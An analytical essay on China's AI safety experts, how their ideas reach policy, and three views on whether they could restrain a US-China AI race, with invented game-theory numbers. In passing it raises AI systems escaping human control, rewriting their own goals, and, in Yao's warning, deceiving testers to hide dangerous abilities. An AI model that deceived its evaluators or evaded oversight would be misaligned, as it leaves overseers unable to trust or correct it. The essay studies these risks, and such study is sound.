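# Chinese AI safety experts and whether they could restrain a Chinese AI race

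## Who China's AI safety experts are and how they reach policymakers

China's AI safety experts are the scientists, policy scholars, standards officials and company engineers who work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Concern about such harm emerged among the country's leading computer scientists around 2020 and spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of these experts warn of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Such harm could come from people misusing AI or from loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them.

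Foreigners are interested in China's AI safety experts largely because of an argument about racing, which means developing advanced AI as fast as possible, at the expense of precautions, to lead or keep from falling behind. Americans who oppose new safety duties for AI companies often argue that China would never slow down. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, a summer 2026 episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, estimates that this reply ends about half of all American arguments over AI policy. The reply would be much weaker if people inside China could slow their own country down, especially if the United States were not racing.

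Such people would form a constituency for restraint, meaning people and bodies inside China who want advanced AI developed or released more slowly or under tighter conditions, and who have some means of bringing that about. It is easy to find people or bodies that meet only one of these conditions. A professor who signs warnings lacks the means if no official consults them, and a regulator that can block a product launch may not want restraint.

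Restraint also comes in degrees. Four levels cover most of what people propose, each shown here with an invented example:

1. Testing and reporting. A company checks whether its new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus and sends the results to a regulator. The launch date does not move.
2. Delaying or limiting a release. A regulator lets the company open its chat service but makes it hold back the open-weight version, the one whose trained parameters anyone could download and which the company could then never recall.
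3. Pausing or capping training. A ministry forbids every laboratory in the country to train a model above a set amount of computing power until the laboratory has passed an agreed control test.
4. Accepting verified international limits. Beijing and Washington sign a common ceiling on training, and each lets the other's inspectors read the power meters of its largest data centres.

Testing takes a company some weeks of staff time. A training cap could make China lose ground to the United States, so a Chinese laboratory's willingness to test is weak evidence that its government would accept a cap.

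### The groups, who pays them and whom they answer to

University scientists have the strongest voice in China's debate on AI policy. In the United States, technology executives dominate that debate. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies instead.

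Tsinghua University in Beijing has the highest concentration of these experts. The best known is Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chaired the advisory body that wrote AI ethics norms for the science ministry in 2021. In July 2026 the university's College of AI opened a safety hub, which its speakers said was modelled on centres in Berkeley and London. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen are at Peking University. Gao has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, a small group of the Communist Party's top leaders. In Shanghai, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance produced Yao (2026), *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, for a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in the city each July. The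 Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, has its own institutes and also awards the title of academician to senior scientists elsewhere, such as Tsinghua's Zhang Bo.

The state pays nearly all of these people. The Ministry of Education oversees the three universities, the Academy reports to the State Council (China's cabinet), and the Party has an organisation inside each. China has no equivalent of the American safety nonprofits, where a few people can pursue an unpopular idea for a decade with money from one rich donor. Cognitive Revolution found that university researchers on ordinary academic career tracks do the analogous work in China.

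The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, does some of the most active technical safety research in China. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit founded in 2018 with government backing and chaired by Huang Tiejun, has not produced much safety research itself, according to Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* It contributes more by hosting discussion, and its yearly conference has included a forum on AI safety since 2023. Zhou and Huang both urge caution, but the state funds their laboratories mainly to advance Chinese AI.

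The state's own technical bodies are closer to policymakers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has tested AI products since 2018. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which companies signed safety commitments. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions as of October 2024, notes that companies submit models for testing partly because a good score reassures customers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts AI standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen. His deputies come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a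 state centre for evaluating security. Zhou, a scientist who worries about loss of control, therefore writes standards alongside officials with other concerns. At the group's first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks, meaning those of the most capable models. TC260's six priorities for the year, published days later, included agent safety, guardrails and data protection but did not mention loss of control or biological misuse.

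Company safety staff work for the firms whose products they check. The CAC oversees these firms, and some deal with it weekly or even daily. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own. That may be changing at some companies. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

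Concordia AI is a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore. It is outside the ministries and universities and has to raise or earn its own money. It publishes surveys of the field, tests models and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, links several of the state and university groups. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origin to leading figures in the field.

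### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes these experts' influence harder to detect in Chinese policy. In a 2018 speech, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, said that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. An engineer could take this to mean systems that do what their operators intend and that people can switch off, while a security official could take it to mean technology that no foreign government can cut off and that stays under the Party's command. Sheehan judged from the context that senior leaders who used the phrase for years mostly meant it in the second sense.

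The gap appears in binding rules. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, examined the standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions sold as a supplement treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. A company can therefore pass an *anquan* test without anyone checking whether its model would help make a weapon.

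The meaning of *anquan* is sometimes clear from context. A July 2024 Party decision called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage on food safety, disaster relief and biological hazards, and dealt with online content elsewhere. Sheehan therefore concluded that the term referred to large-scale threats to the public. When the context is unclear, the word's appearance in a policy is weak evidence that policymakers have taken up the scientists' concern.

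### From an expert's idea to a binding rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces the clauses of finished rules back to their sources and finds that many people besides Xi shape them, though foreign observers often assume he decides everything. It describes a funnel with four layers: events in the world, the outlook of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy that drafts the text. In the world of ideas, scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what the problem is and what to do about it. They do not make the decisions, but officials take many provisions from their debate. Proposals also move back and forth between the layers, so the sequence below is typical but not fixed.

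Experts' influence on policy usually begins with their writing and closed-door advice. In 2016, after a scandal over medical advertising on the search engine Baidu, law professor Liu Deliang proposed that companies register their algorithms with the state. Years later, an expert consulted by the CAC on its first algorithm rules pointed to a directory of algorithms that New York City had just created. The rules set up a registry. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, cannot say which suggestion influenced the rules, as is typical of advice given in private. Many ideas go no further. Two groups of legal scholars have drafted entire AI laws, and both included extreme risks in their proposals in the spring of 2026, but according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear whether the state would pass any such law.

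Think tanks then sort ideas and write them up in a form that officials can use. Their reports can play down a concern as easily as raise it. AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Companies are also active at this stage. In 2020 the research arm of the technology giant Tencent urged officials to replace the word "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis". Regulators adopted the term along with Tencent's wider definition, and so regulated more than they had first intended.

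Non-binding frameworks, such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks, name risks and recommend measures. Experts can get many of their ideas into these documents because they impose little burden on anyone.

Safety ideas begin to place burdens on companies when they are written into standards, but they are often dropped at that stage. TC260's first draft of its tests for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deceptive AI and biological weapons, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that the first draft of the more authoritative national standard left them out. The CAC enforced the remaining tests through the algorithm registry. Companies only had to file their algorithms, but from 2023 officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which turned a filing into something close to a licence. An early draft of the tests required less than 4 percent objectionable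 material in any training dataset and more than 90 percent acceptable answers to sensitive prompts. This is restraint at the second level, applied mostly to political content. Regulators could use the same mechanism to test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

Ministry rules are directly binding. The CAC usually drafts them, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and then has those ministries co-sign so that they will help enforce the rules. Other ministries do the same in their own fields. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees for AI projects, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of AI Safety in China.

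The clearest case of experts changing such a rule concerns food delivery. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying riders whose routes and deadlines were set by an algorithm. In September 2020 a magazine drew on their research in an exposé about riders running red lights, and sometimes dying, to meet those deadlines. The article went viral and caused an outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" in setting delivery times, and in August the CAC included protections for such workers in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The rules took effect in March 2022. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the protections.

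Party decisions take precedence over all this and often come earlier. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee had already called for measures on recommendation algorithms, because news apps were weakening its control over what people read. The sociologists added a clause to a rule that the Party wanted for its own reasons. Scientists who seek limits on AI development would likewise find it easier to add to a rule already planned than to persuade the Party that it needed one.

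### What experts in this system cannot do

The delivery case also shows the limits on activism. While officials were taking up the riders' grievance, police were detaining the leaders of riders' strikes, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021. In Sheehan's view, the state routinely arrests people who organise without permission and then enacts policies that address the cause of the anger. AI scientists can therefore publish warnings or advise ministries, but they cannot campaign publicly against a Party priority, hold street protests or form independent pressure groups.

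AI development is a priority for China's leadership, and policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Few experts challenge a priority the leadership has set, and officials will not consider a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. Logogram argues that experts have considerable room where the leadership has not made up its mind. Huang Tiejun used that room in 2023 when he signed an international letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which subjects experts can discuss freely. When the host of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* asked a Chinese professor of AI safety whether people in China read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario of runaway AI, the professor said it was "too political".

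These limits make an expert's silence hard to interpret. Someone who never calls for a training cap may think a cap is unnecessary, or may support one but think it unwise to say so.

### Sources with a stake

Much of what English readers know about this community comes from people who belong to it or work with it. Concordia AI both tracks the field and promotes it, and its work benefits from a strong and growing community. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on a risk management framework. It has also collected examples of good practice with CAICT and co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment. Zhang Bo, one of the scientists who warn about unsafe AI, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

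The circle of Western specialists is also small. Sheehan and Scott Singer both work at Carnegie, and China Media Project found that they had written a paper on international AI safety with two scientists who had input into the generative AI standards. China Media Project accuses Western researchers of imagining a convergence between Chinese and Western ideas of safety. Critics who monitor censorship will also tend to notice one meaning of *anquan* first, the political one. One such group, Human Rights in China, describes political requirements built into AI standards in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026*.

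None of this makes the reporting false. The newsletter that welcomed CAICT's broader safety benchmark in 2026 also pointed out that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of it. Most of the dates, texts and appointments reported are public and can be checked. Judgements that a step "signals" rising priority deserve more caution, particularly when the step is a statement or a committee and no company has yet had to change its plans because of it.

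## Three views on whether these experts could restrain a race

Observers interpret the same Chinese statements, committees and standards in three ways. On the self-restraint view, concern about catastrophic risk is real, growing and shared by senior figures, so it could lead China to hold back on its own. On the development-first view, China's leaders will choose development whatever their experts tell them. On the conditional view, the experts can win restraint only if the United States also holds back.

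Which view is right matters for American policy. If the self-restraint view is right, the United States could slow down without much fear that China would overtake it, but not if the development-first view is right. On the conditional view, what China does depends partly on what the United States does.

### Two meanings of "absent US pressure"

People often ask whether China would hold back "absent US pressure", which can mean two things. One is the absence of competitive pressure, which the United States now applies by racing to build the most capable AI and by restricting China, above all through its ban on exports of the most advanced AI chips.

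The other meaning is persuasion by American scientists, officials and company heads, who urge China to take the dangers seriously. Without it, Chinese experts would have to make the case at home on their own.

Americans can put pressure on China by racing it, by urging restraint, or by doing both. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) recounts that he also wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China. President Trump continues the race but does little to urge restraint. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected anything that could control or restrain superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання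 ШІ*.

It is hard to measure how much Chinese concern depends on foreign persuasion. One researcher collected more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four recent Western essays on advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that most gave urgent and credible summaries, though they often avoided US-China competition and Party control. Western arguments therefore reach Chinese readers even when no American official presses them on Beijing. Direct urging can backfire. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, saw both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as ways of containing China.

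The three views disagree mainly about competitive pressure: what China would do if the United States were not racing or restricting it.

### View one: concern could restrain China by itself

The argument for self-restraint has four steps:

1. China's most eminent computer scientists believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The same people sit on the bodies that advise the government.
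3. Their concerns have begun to appear in the words of the leadership.
4. Leaders who accept the danger will slow AI down, because they have the power to do so and would suffer from a catastrophe themselves.

Sheehan's 2024 article for Carnegie supplies much of the evidence for the first three steps. It traces one phrase from an expert committee to the top leadership. Xue Lan's committee wrote in its 2021 ethics norms that AI should always remain under human control. In October 2023 Xi endorsed the principle in nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. This is better evidence of influence than a general reference to *anquan*, because the phrase refers to a specific concern.

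The language has become stronger since then. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of improvement in AI, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

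The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, makes a similar case in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a July memo updated in October. The memo quotes Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, and Chinese diplomats and scientists. This range of speakers is its main strength, because warnings from professors alone would be easier to dismiss.

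The update shows how fast the material is changing and how much depends on interpretation. In July MIRI wrote that Xi had warned that AI could escape human control. In October it removed that paraphrase and kept only his own words, a call to refine measures "to forestall loss of control". The October version also added a September document where TC260 described AI as showing a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

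MIRI picked these statements to demonstrate China's desire to coordinate, so the memo cannot show how typical they are. For example, it leaves out another part of Xi's July speech, where Mint reports that he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a veiled criticism of American chip controls.

Neither MIRI nor Sheehan goes as far as claiming that China would restrain itself. MIRI claims only that China is willing to coordinate, and most of the official statements it quotes call for global rules or international cooperation. A government can sincerely want common rules and still refuse to hold back alone, so MIRI's memo supports the conditional view at least as well as the self-restraint view.

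Sheehan is more cautious still. In 2024 he judged that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety. He called binding international agreements on the most advanced AI "a long shot" and saw more room for narrow technical exchange. He cited a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because each side was safer if the other had it. Such an exchange on AI would not require either country to slow down.

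The fourth step therefore needs other support, and the best is the Party's own interests. An AI system that people cannot switch off would threaten the Party's control as much as anyone's safety. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed threats to Communist Party rule among the risks of AI, though he focused on foreign adversaries who might exploit the technology. Because China's leaders care so much about control, they might need less persuading than an American administration that fears regulation more.

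The Chinese state can also hold companies back once it decides to. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes how Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI. Several major products came out after the rules took effect in August. This delay was restraint at the second level, but it is weak evidence of how the state would act on catastrophic risk, since political content was a central concern of those rules.

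The weak point in the argument is that a scientist can take the danger seriously without wanting China to develop AI more slowly. In 2021 Gao Wen co-wrote a paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion unless people took sufficient countermeasures, but late in 2026 he opposed a general slowdown. His two positions are consistent if better safeguards would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

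### View two: development comes first whatever the experts say

Two groups hold this view. Chinese officials and some senior scientists argue openly that AI needs rules but not a slowdown. Outside sceptics argue that Chinese talk of safety mostly serves other purposes.

#### AI as a governable technology

CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain its risks. They take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it. Since early 2026 they have also pushed to bring AI into every industry as a new source of economic growth.

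Senior scientists defended this position at a Hong Kong forum covered in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen said. He argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, and should aim restrictions at systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and steady innovation coexist. He wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace of development, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

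The aviation comparison is the best argument for this position. Engineers build AI, so they can test it, find faults and correct them, as they do with aircraft. A general slowdown would delay medical, industrial and scientific benefits along with the dangerous systems. Targeted rules would preserve most of those benefits.

The comparison with aviation fails if the first serious AI accident is too large to recover from. Investigators can learn from an air crash because it destroys one aircraft and leaves the rest of the industry intact. At the same forum, Xue Lan raised another difficulty, that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a regulator who waits for evidence may get it too late.

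Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals could still matter, because a broad rule against them might also cover the work on self-improving AI that some Chinese companies have planned. Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, told its staff in July 2026 that it would spend two years on self-improving systems. Scientists who reject a general slowdown could therefore end up supporting a limit on the most dangerous kind of training.

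Their sense of danger may also depend on how advanced Chinese AI is. Mint found that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories think an existential threat is distant, partly because they believe they are months or more behind American laboratories. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in US laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour. If so, concern could grow as Chinese models catch up, though by then Chinese companies would also have more to lose by stopping.

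#### Safety talk as political control and diplomacy

China Media Project makes the main outside case for scepticism. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that foreign researchers welcomed as similar to Western commitments. Ten of them also contributed to the generative AI standards, whose list of risks begins with political violations. China Media Project infers that the companies understand "safety" in the pledge largely as the Party does.

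It then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a request that the political standards make sensitive. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied with statements about the government's work for ethnic minorities and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some, but added praise for official initiatives. The test was small, with only a few questions to three models, and the replies fit the published standards. They show that companies comply with political requirements, but not that the same companies ignore catastrophic risk, because a developer can work on both.

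China Media Project's broader point is that the Party's political goals for AI constrain scientists and companies, however sincere their concern.

Sceptics also see diplomatic motives behind China's support for AI safety. Sheehan noted that China had reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risk by some thirty governments and the European Union, even if its leaders did not share the concern. Officials feared that other countries would write the rules without them, and the declaration placed no new requirements on signatories. China's AI safety association fits this explanation too, since AI Frontiers described it in October 2025 as mainly a platform for engagement abroad, without dedicated staff or its own budget.

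However, a government can want political control and also want to prevent a catastrophe, and the CAC's filing system could serve both aims. The sceptics' evidence is therefore more relevant to what officials want today than to what they could do.

The two versions of the development-first view also lead to different predictions. If officials sincerely believe that AI is governable, a serious accident or a convincing experiment could change their minds. If they talk about safety for diplomatic advantage, an accident might change little beyond their speeches.

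### View three: restraint depends on the United States

Supporters of the conditional view think that many Chinese leaders and advisers could accept restraint, but that an American race makes restraint too dangerous for them. They start from the claim that China is not yet racing towards the most powerful forms of AI.

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out that claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Most influential Chinese advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the leadership had not made it a national goal. The state was instead promoting the use of AI across the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

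More recent evidence is mixed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Chinese companies have become more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AGI but do not yet expect systems far beyond human ability. The claim that China is not racing is therefore stronger for the state than for its companies.

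Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could create a severe security dilemma, a situation in which one state's efforts to make itself safe make another feel less safe. If AI began to improve itself quickly, the leading state might gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. Some analysts fear that such AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so disable its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. But even if he is right, leaders' fear of losing their deterrent can still drive a race.

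For this reason, Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to improve safety, both on its own and through cooperation. The strongest reply to Chinese experts who urge caution is that the Americans will build the technology anyway, and American restraint would weaken that reply.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the argument more exact. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people picture it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains and prefers racing if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and which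 one occurs depends on whether the two sides trust each other.

*The Manhattan Trap* treats losing control of one's own AI as just as bad for a state as a rival gaining a decisive military advantage. Even a selfish government that accepted this comparison would have no reason to risk racing if its rival had stopped.

The conditional view is hard to test because the United States has kept racing while Chinese concern has grown, so no one has seen how China would act if the United States held back. Trump said he and Xi agreed on some "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen, but he also refused limits on the technology at the same summit.

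### An illustration with invented numbers

A small example shows how the three views can rest on different estimates of the same quantities. The numbers have no unit and measure nothing in the real world. Suppose that China's leaders weigh:

- G, the gain they see in racing when the United States does not race.
- T, the extra cost of holding back when the United States does race, such as military weakness or dependence on American technology.
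- D, the damage they expect from their own racing, including loss of control.

If the United States does not race, China's leaders restrain their country when D is greater than G. If the United States races, they also lose T by restraining it, so they do so only when D is greater than G + T.

Let G be 3 and T be 4. The damage that leaders expect must then exceed 3 if the United States holds back, and 7 if it races.

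| Damage leaders expect (D) | United States holds back | United States races | View that this fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | China races | China races | Development first |
| 5 | China restrains | China races | Conditional |
| 9 | China restrains | China restrains | Self-restraint |

The conditional view holds whenever D lies between G and G + T. The more leaders fear falling behind a racing America, the larger T is and the wider that range becomes. If T were zero, American conduct would make no difference to them.

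Experts can change the result by raising D, for example with an experiment in which a Chinese model evades its operators. If leaders start with D at 2, the experts must raise it above 3 when the United States holds back but above 7 when it races, so American restraint makes their task much easier.

The experts can also lower G by persuading leaders that racing would bring little. If G fell from 3 to 1 while D stayed at 2, China would hold back when the United States did. It would still race if the United States raced, because the threshold would then be 5.

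Doubts about AGI complicate this second route. An adviser who thinks AGI is decades away sees little to gain from racing and little to fear from it, so both G and D are low. China would then look restrained even though no one had chosen restraint. If its leaders came to believe AGI was near, both G and D would rise, and the outcome would depend on which rose faster.

#### A fuller model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model in a paper that has not had peer review. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four things shape the choice:

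- The capability gap, meaning how far the frontrunner leads.
- The winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe victory worth 1.
- Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and with what capability.

Each state has two thresholds for the cost of losing control. Above the lower threshold, it pauses if its rival pauses. It may need to see a higher cost to pause while its rival races. These thresholds correspond to G and G + T in the simpler example.

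The model produces four kinds of world. When both states see a very high cost, both pause ("safe harmony"). When both see a low cost, both race ("preemption"). Preemption is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, each will pause if it believes the other will ("trust"). In the fourth world, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake ("subversion").

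Subversion is a serious problem for the conditional view. Americans usually describe China as behind in the race, and a rival that has stopped is easier to catch, so an American pause could increase the gain Beijing sees in racing. In the simple example, if the pause raised G from 3 to 6, leaders with D at 5 would race even though the United States had held back.

Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is moderately uncertain whether either side could build superintelligence. They assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

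A simplified calculation shows how bad a government would have to consider the catastrophe for that figure to justify a pause. Suppose a lagging country would certainly lose everything if it paused, and would certainly win if it raced against a rival that had paused. Racing then gives it an 85 percent chance of a safe victory and a 15 percent chance of the catastrophe. It should pause only if it considers the catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). If experts persuaded it that the risk was 30 percent, that threshold would fall to about 2.3.

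Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see this cost as high. Much of their support comes from open letters and opinion polls, including polls of Americans, which are weak evidence of how high the Politburo thinks the cost is.

### Where the simple example breaks down

The Party leadership, ministries, provinces and companies all make decisions in China, and they have different gains and fears. A company that races collects the revenue and prestige, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. The leadership might put D at 5 while a developer puts its own share of D at 1. Restraint would then depend on whether regulators could make the developer obey.

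Chinese regulators may not enforce AI rules consistently. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, describes the CAC and the science ministry as enforcing the rules selectively and unevenly, in campaigns that follow state or Party mandates. Such regulators could act very fast on a rule while the leadership cared about it, then let it lapse when the leadership lost interest. The essay treats this weakness as manageable, since regulators can be competent and open to oversight without being independent.

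China may also expect less damage from its own racing when the United States races. If American AI is likely to cause a global catastrophe anyway, Chinese restraint does less to prevent one. Suppose Chinese leaders think their racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe by itself and put D at 9. If an American race separately carried a 30 percent risk, Chinese racing would add only 10.5 percentage points, because in 30 percent of cases the catastrophe would happen anyway. D would fall in proportion to 6.3, which is below the threshold of 7, and China would race.

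A general warning about AI can therefore weaken the case for China holding back alone while strengthening the case for a joint agreement. Leaders who fully accepted their scientists' warnings might still conclude that China should slow down only if the United States does too.

Finally, Beijing would need to know whether the United States was really holding back. Let q be the probability its leaders assign to this. They would hold back too if D were greater than G + (1 − q) × T. If G is 3, T is 4 and D is 5, they would need to think American restraint more likely than not. If D is 4, they would need to be more than 75 percent sure of it.

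Such confidence is hard to obtain because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues draw this contrast and add that current measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A public promise by an American president would do little to raise q if Chinese leaders suspected that training continued in secret. Inspections or other checks could do more, and Washington would need the same assurance about China.

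### The facts in dispute

The three views part on the following questions of fact:

1. **How much danger do China's leaders see?** Scientists' warnings show what scientists think. Stronger evidence would be a decision in which leaders accepted a real economic or military cost to reduce catastrophic risk.
2. **What do leaders think racing would bring?** If they want AI mainly for factories, hospitals and public services, the gain from reaching superintelligence first may look small. A state programme to build it, with its own budget and computing power, would point the other way.
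3. **Which kind of *anquan* do regulators enforce?** Sceptics expect officials to block models over political content and to let dangerous abilities pass. A single release delayed because a model could help make a biological weapon would count against them.
4. **Can Chinese scientists win restraint when it conflicts with a state priority?** The delivery riders' case shows experts shaping a rule that the Party already wanted. The self-restraint view needs cases in which scientists changed the leadership's mind.
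5. **Will companies accept limits that cost them money or rank?** Signing a pledge is cheap. Withholding a strong model from download while competitors release theirs is expensive, and a company that did so for safety reasons would give better evidence.
6. **Does Chinese conduct respond to American conduct?** After Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing pushed domestic companies to match it, according to Mint. The conditional view predicts the reverse as well: Chinese experts should gain ground when American laboratories hold back. If an American slowdown only encouraged Chinese companies to catch up, the development-first view would be stronger.
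7. **Can each side check the other?** Even leaders on both sides who preferred joint restraint could end up racing if neither could detect a breach in time.

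## What Chinese scientists and company leaders say about catastrophic risk

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and a few have signed calls to stop training the most powerful systems. Other equally senior scientists reject a slowdown, and company leaders mostly talk about catching up with the United States. In judging whether these people could restrain a race, what they ask for matters more than how alarming they sound.

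### Warnings of extinction and loss of control

Zeng Yi has given the bluntest warnings. In July 2023, while leading an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. His reason for the long-term fear, as quoted by MIRI, was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He added that giving it such reasons might take decades.

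He has said much the same in China. On 4 July 2026 he spoke at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. He was by then a professor at Renmin University and head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. According to Guancha's Chinese-language news report *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he repeated that AI might replace people and drive them to extinction. He argued that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let AI make decisions for them. He expected a social disaster if people gave up control of their own actions, beginning with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

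Zeng's advice against handing decisions to agents conflicts with state policy, namely the government's AI Plus plan, which Gong Ke described to a panel in January 2026. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) summarises the plan's targets as 70 percent penetration of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Zeng did not mention the plan in the remarks that Guancha reported. Still, his warning is better evidence of conviction than a general worry about the future, because it concerns something the government is promoting now.

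Zeng's argument does not fully support his warning. No aircraft is certain to be safe either, so his rule also depends on AI failures being harder to recover from than air crashes.

Turing Award winner Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," and he called for attention to existential risks to humanity. A model that can deceive its testers could hide a dangerous ability and pass their tests. If Yao is right, testing and reporting will protect people less as models improve, and stricter restraints will matter more.

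Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2023 he compared AI with nuclear technology and said that, given the choice, humankind might have done best never to discover uranium and radium. He did not ask for any action in that remark, and "given the choice" implies that humankind had no choice.

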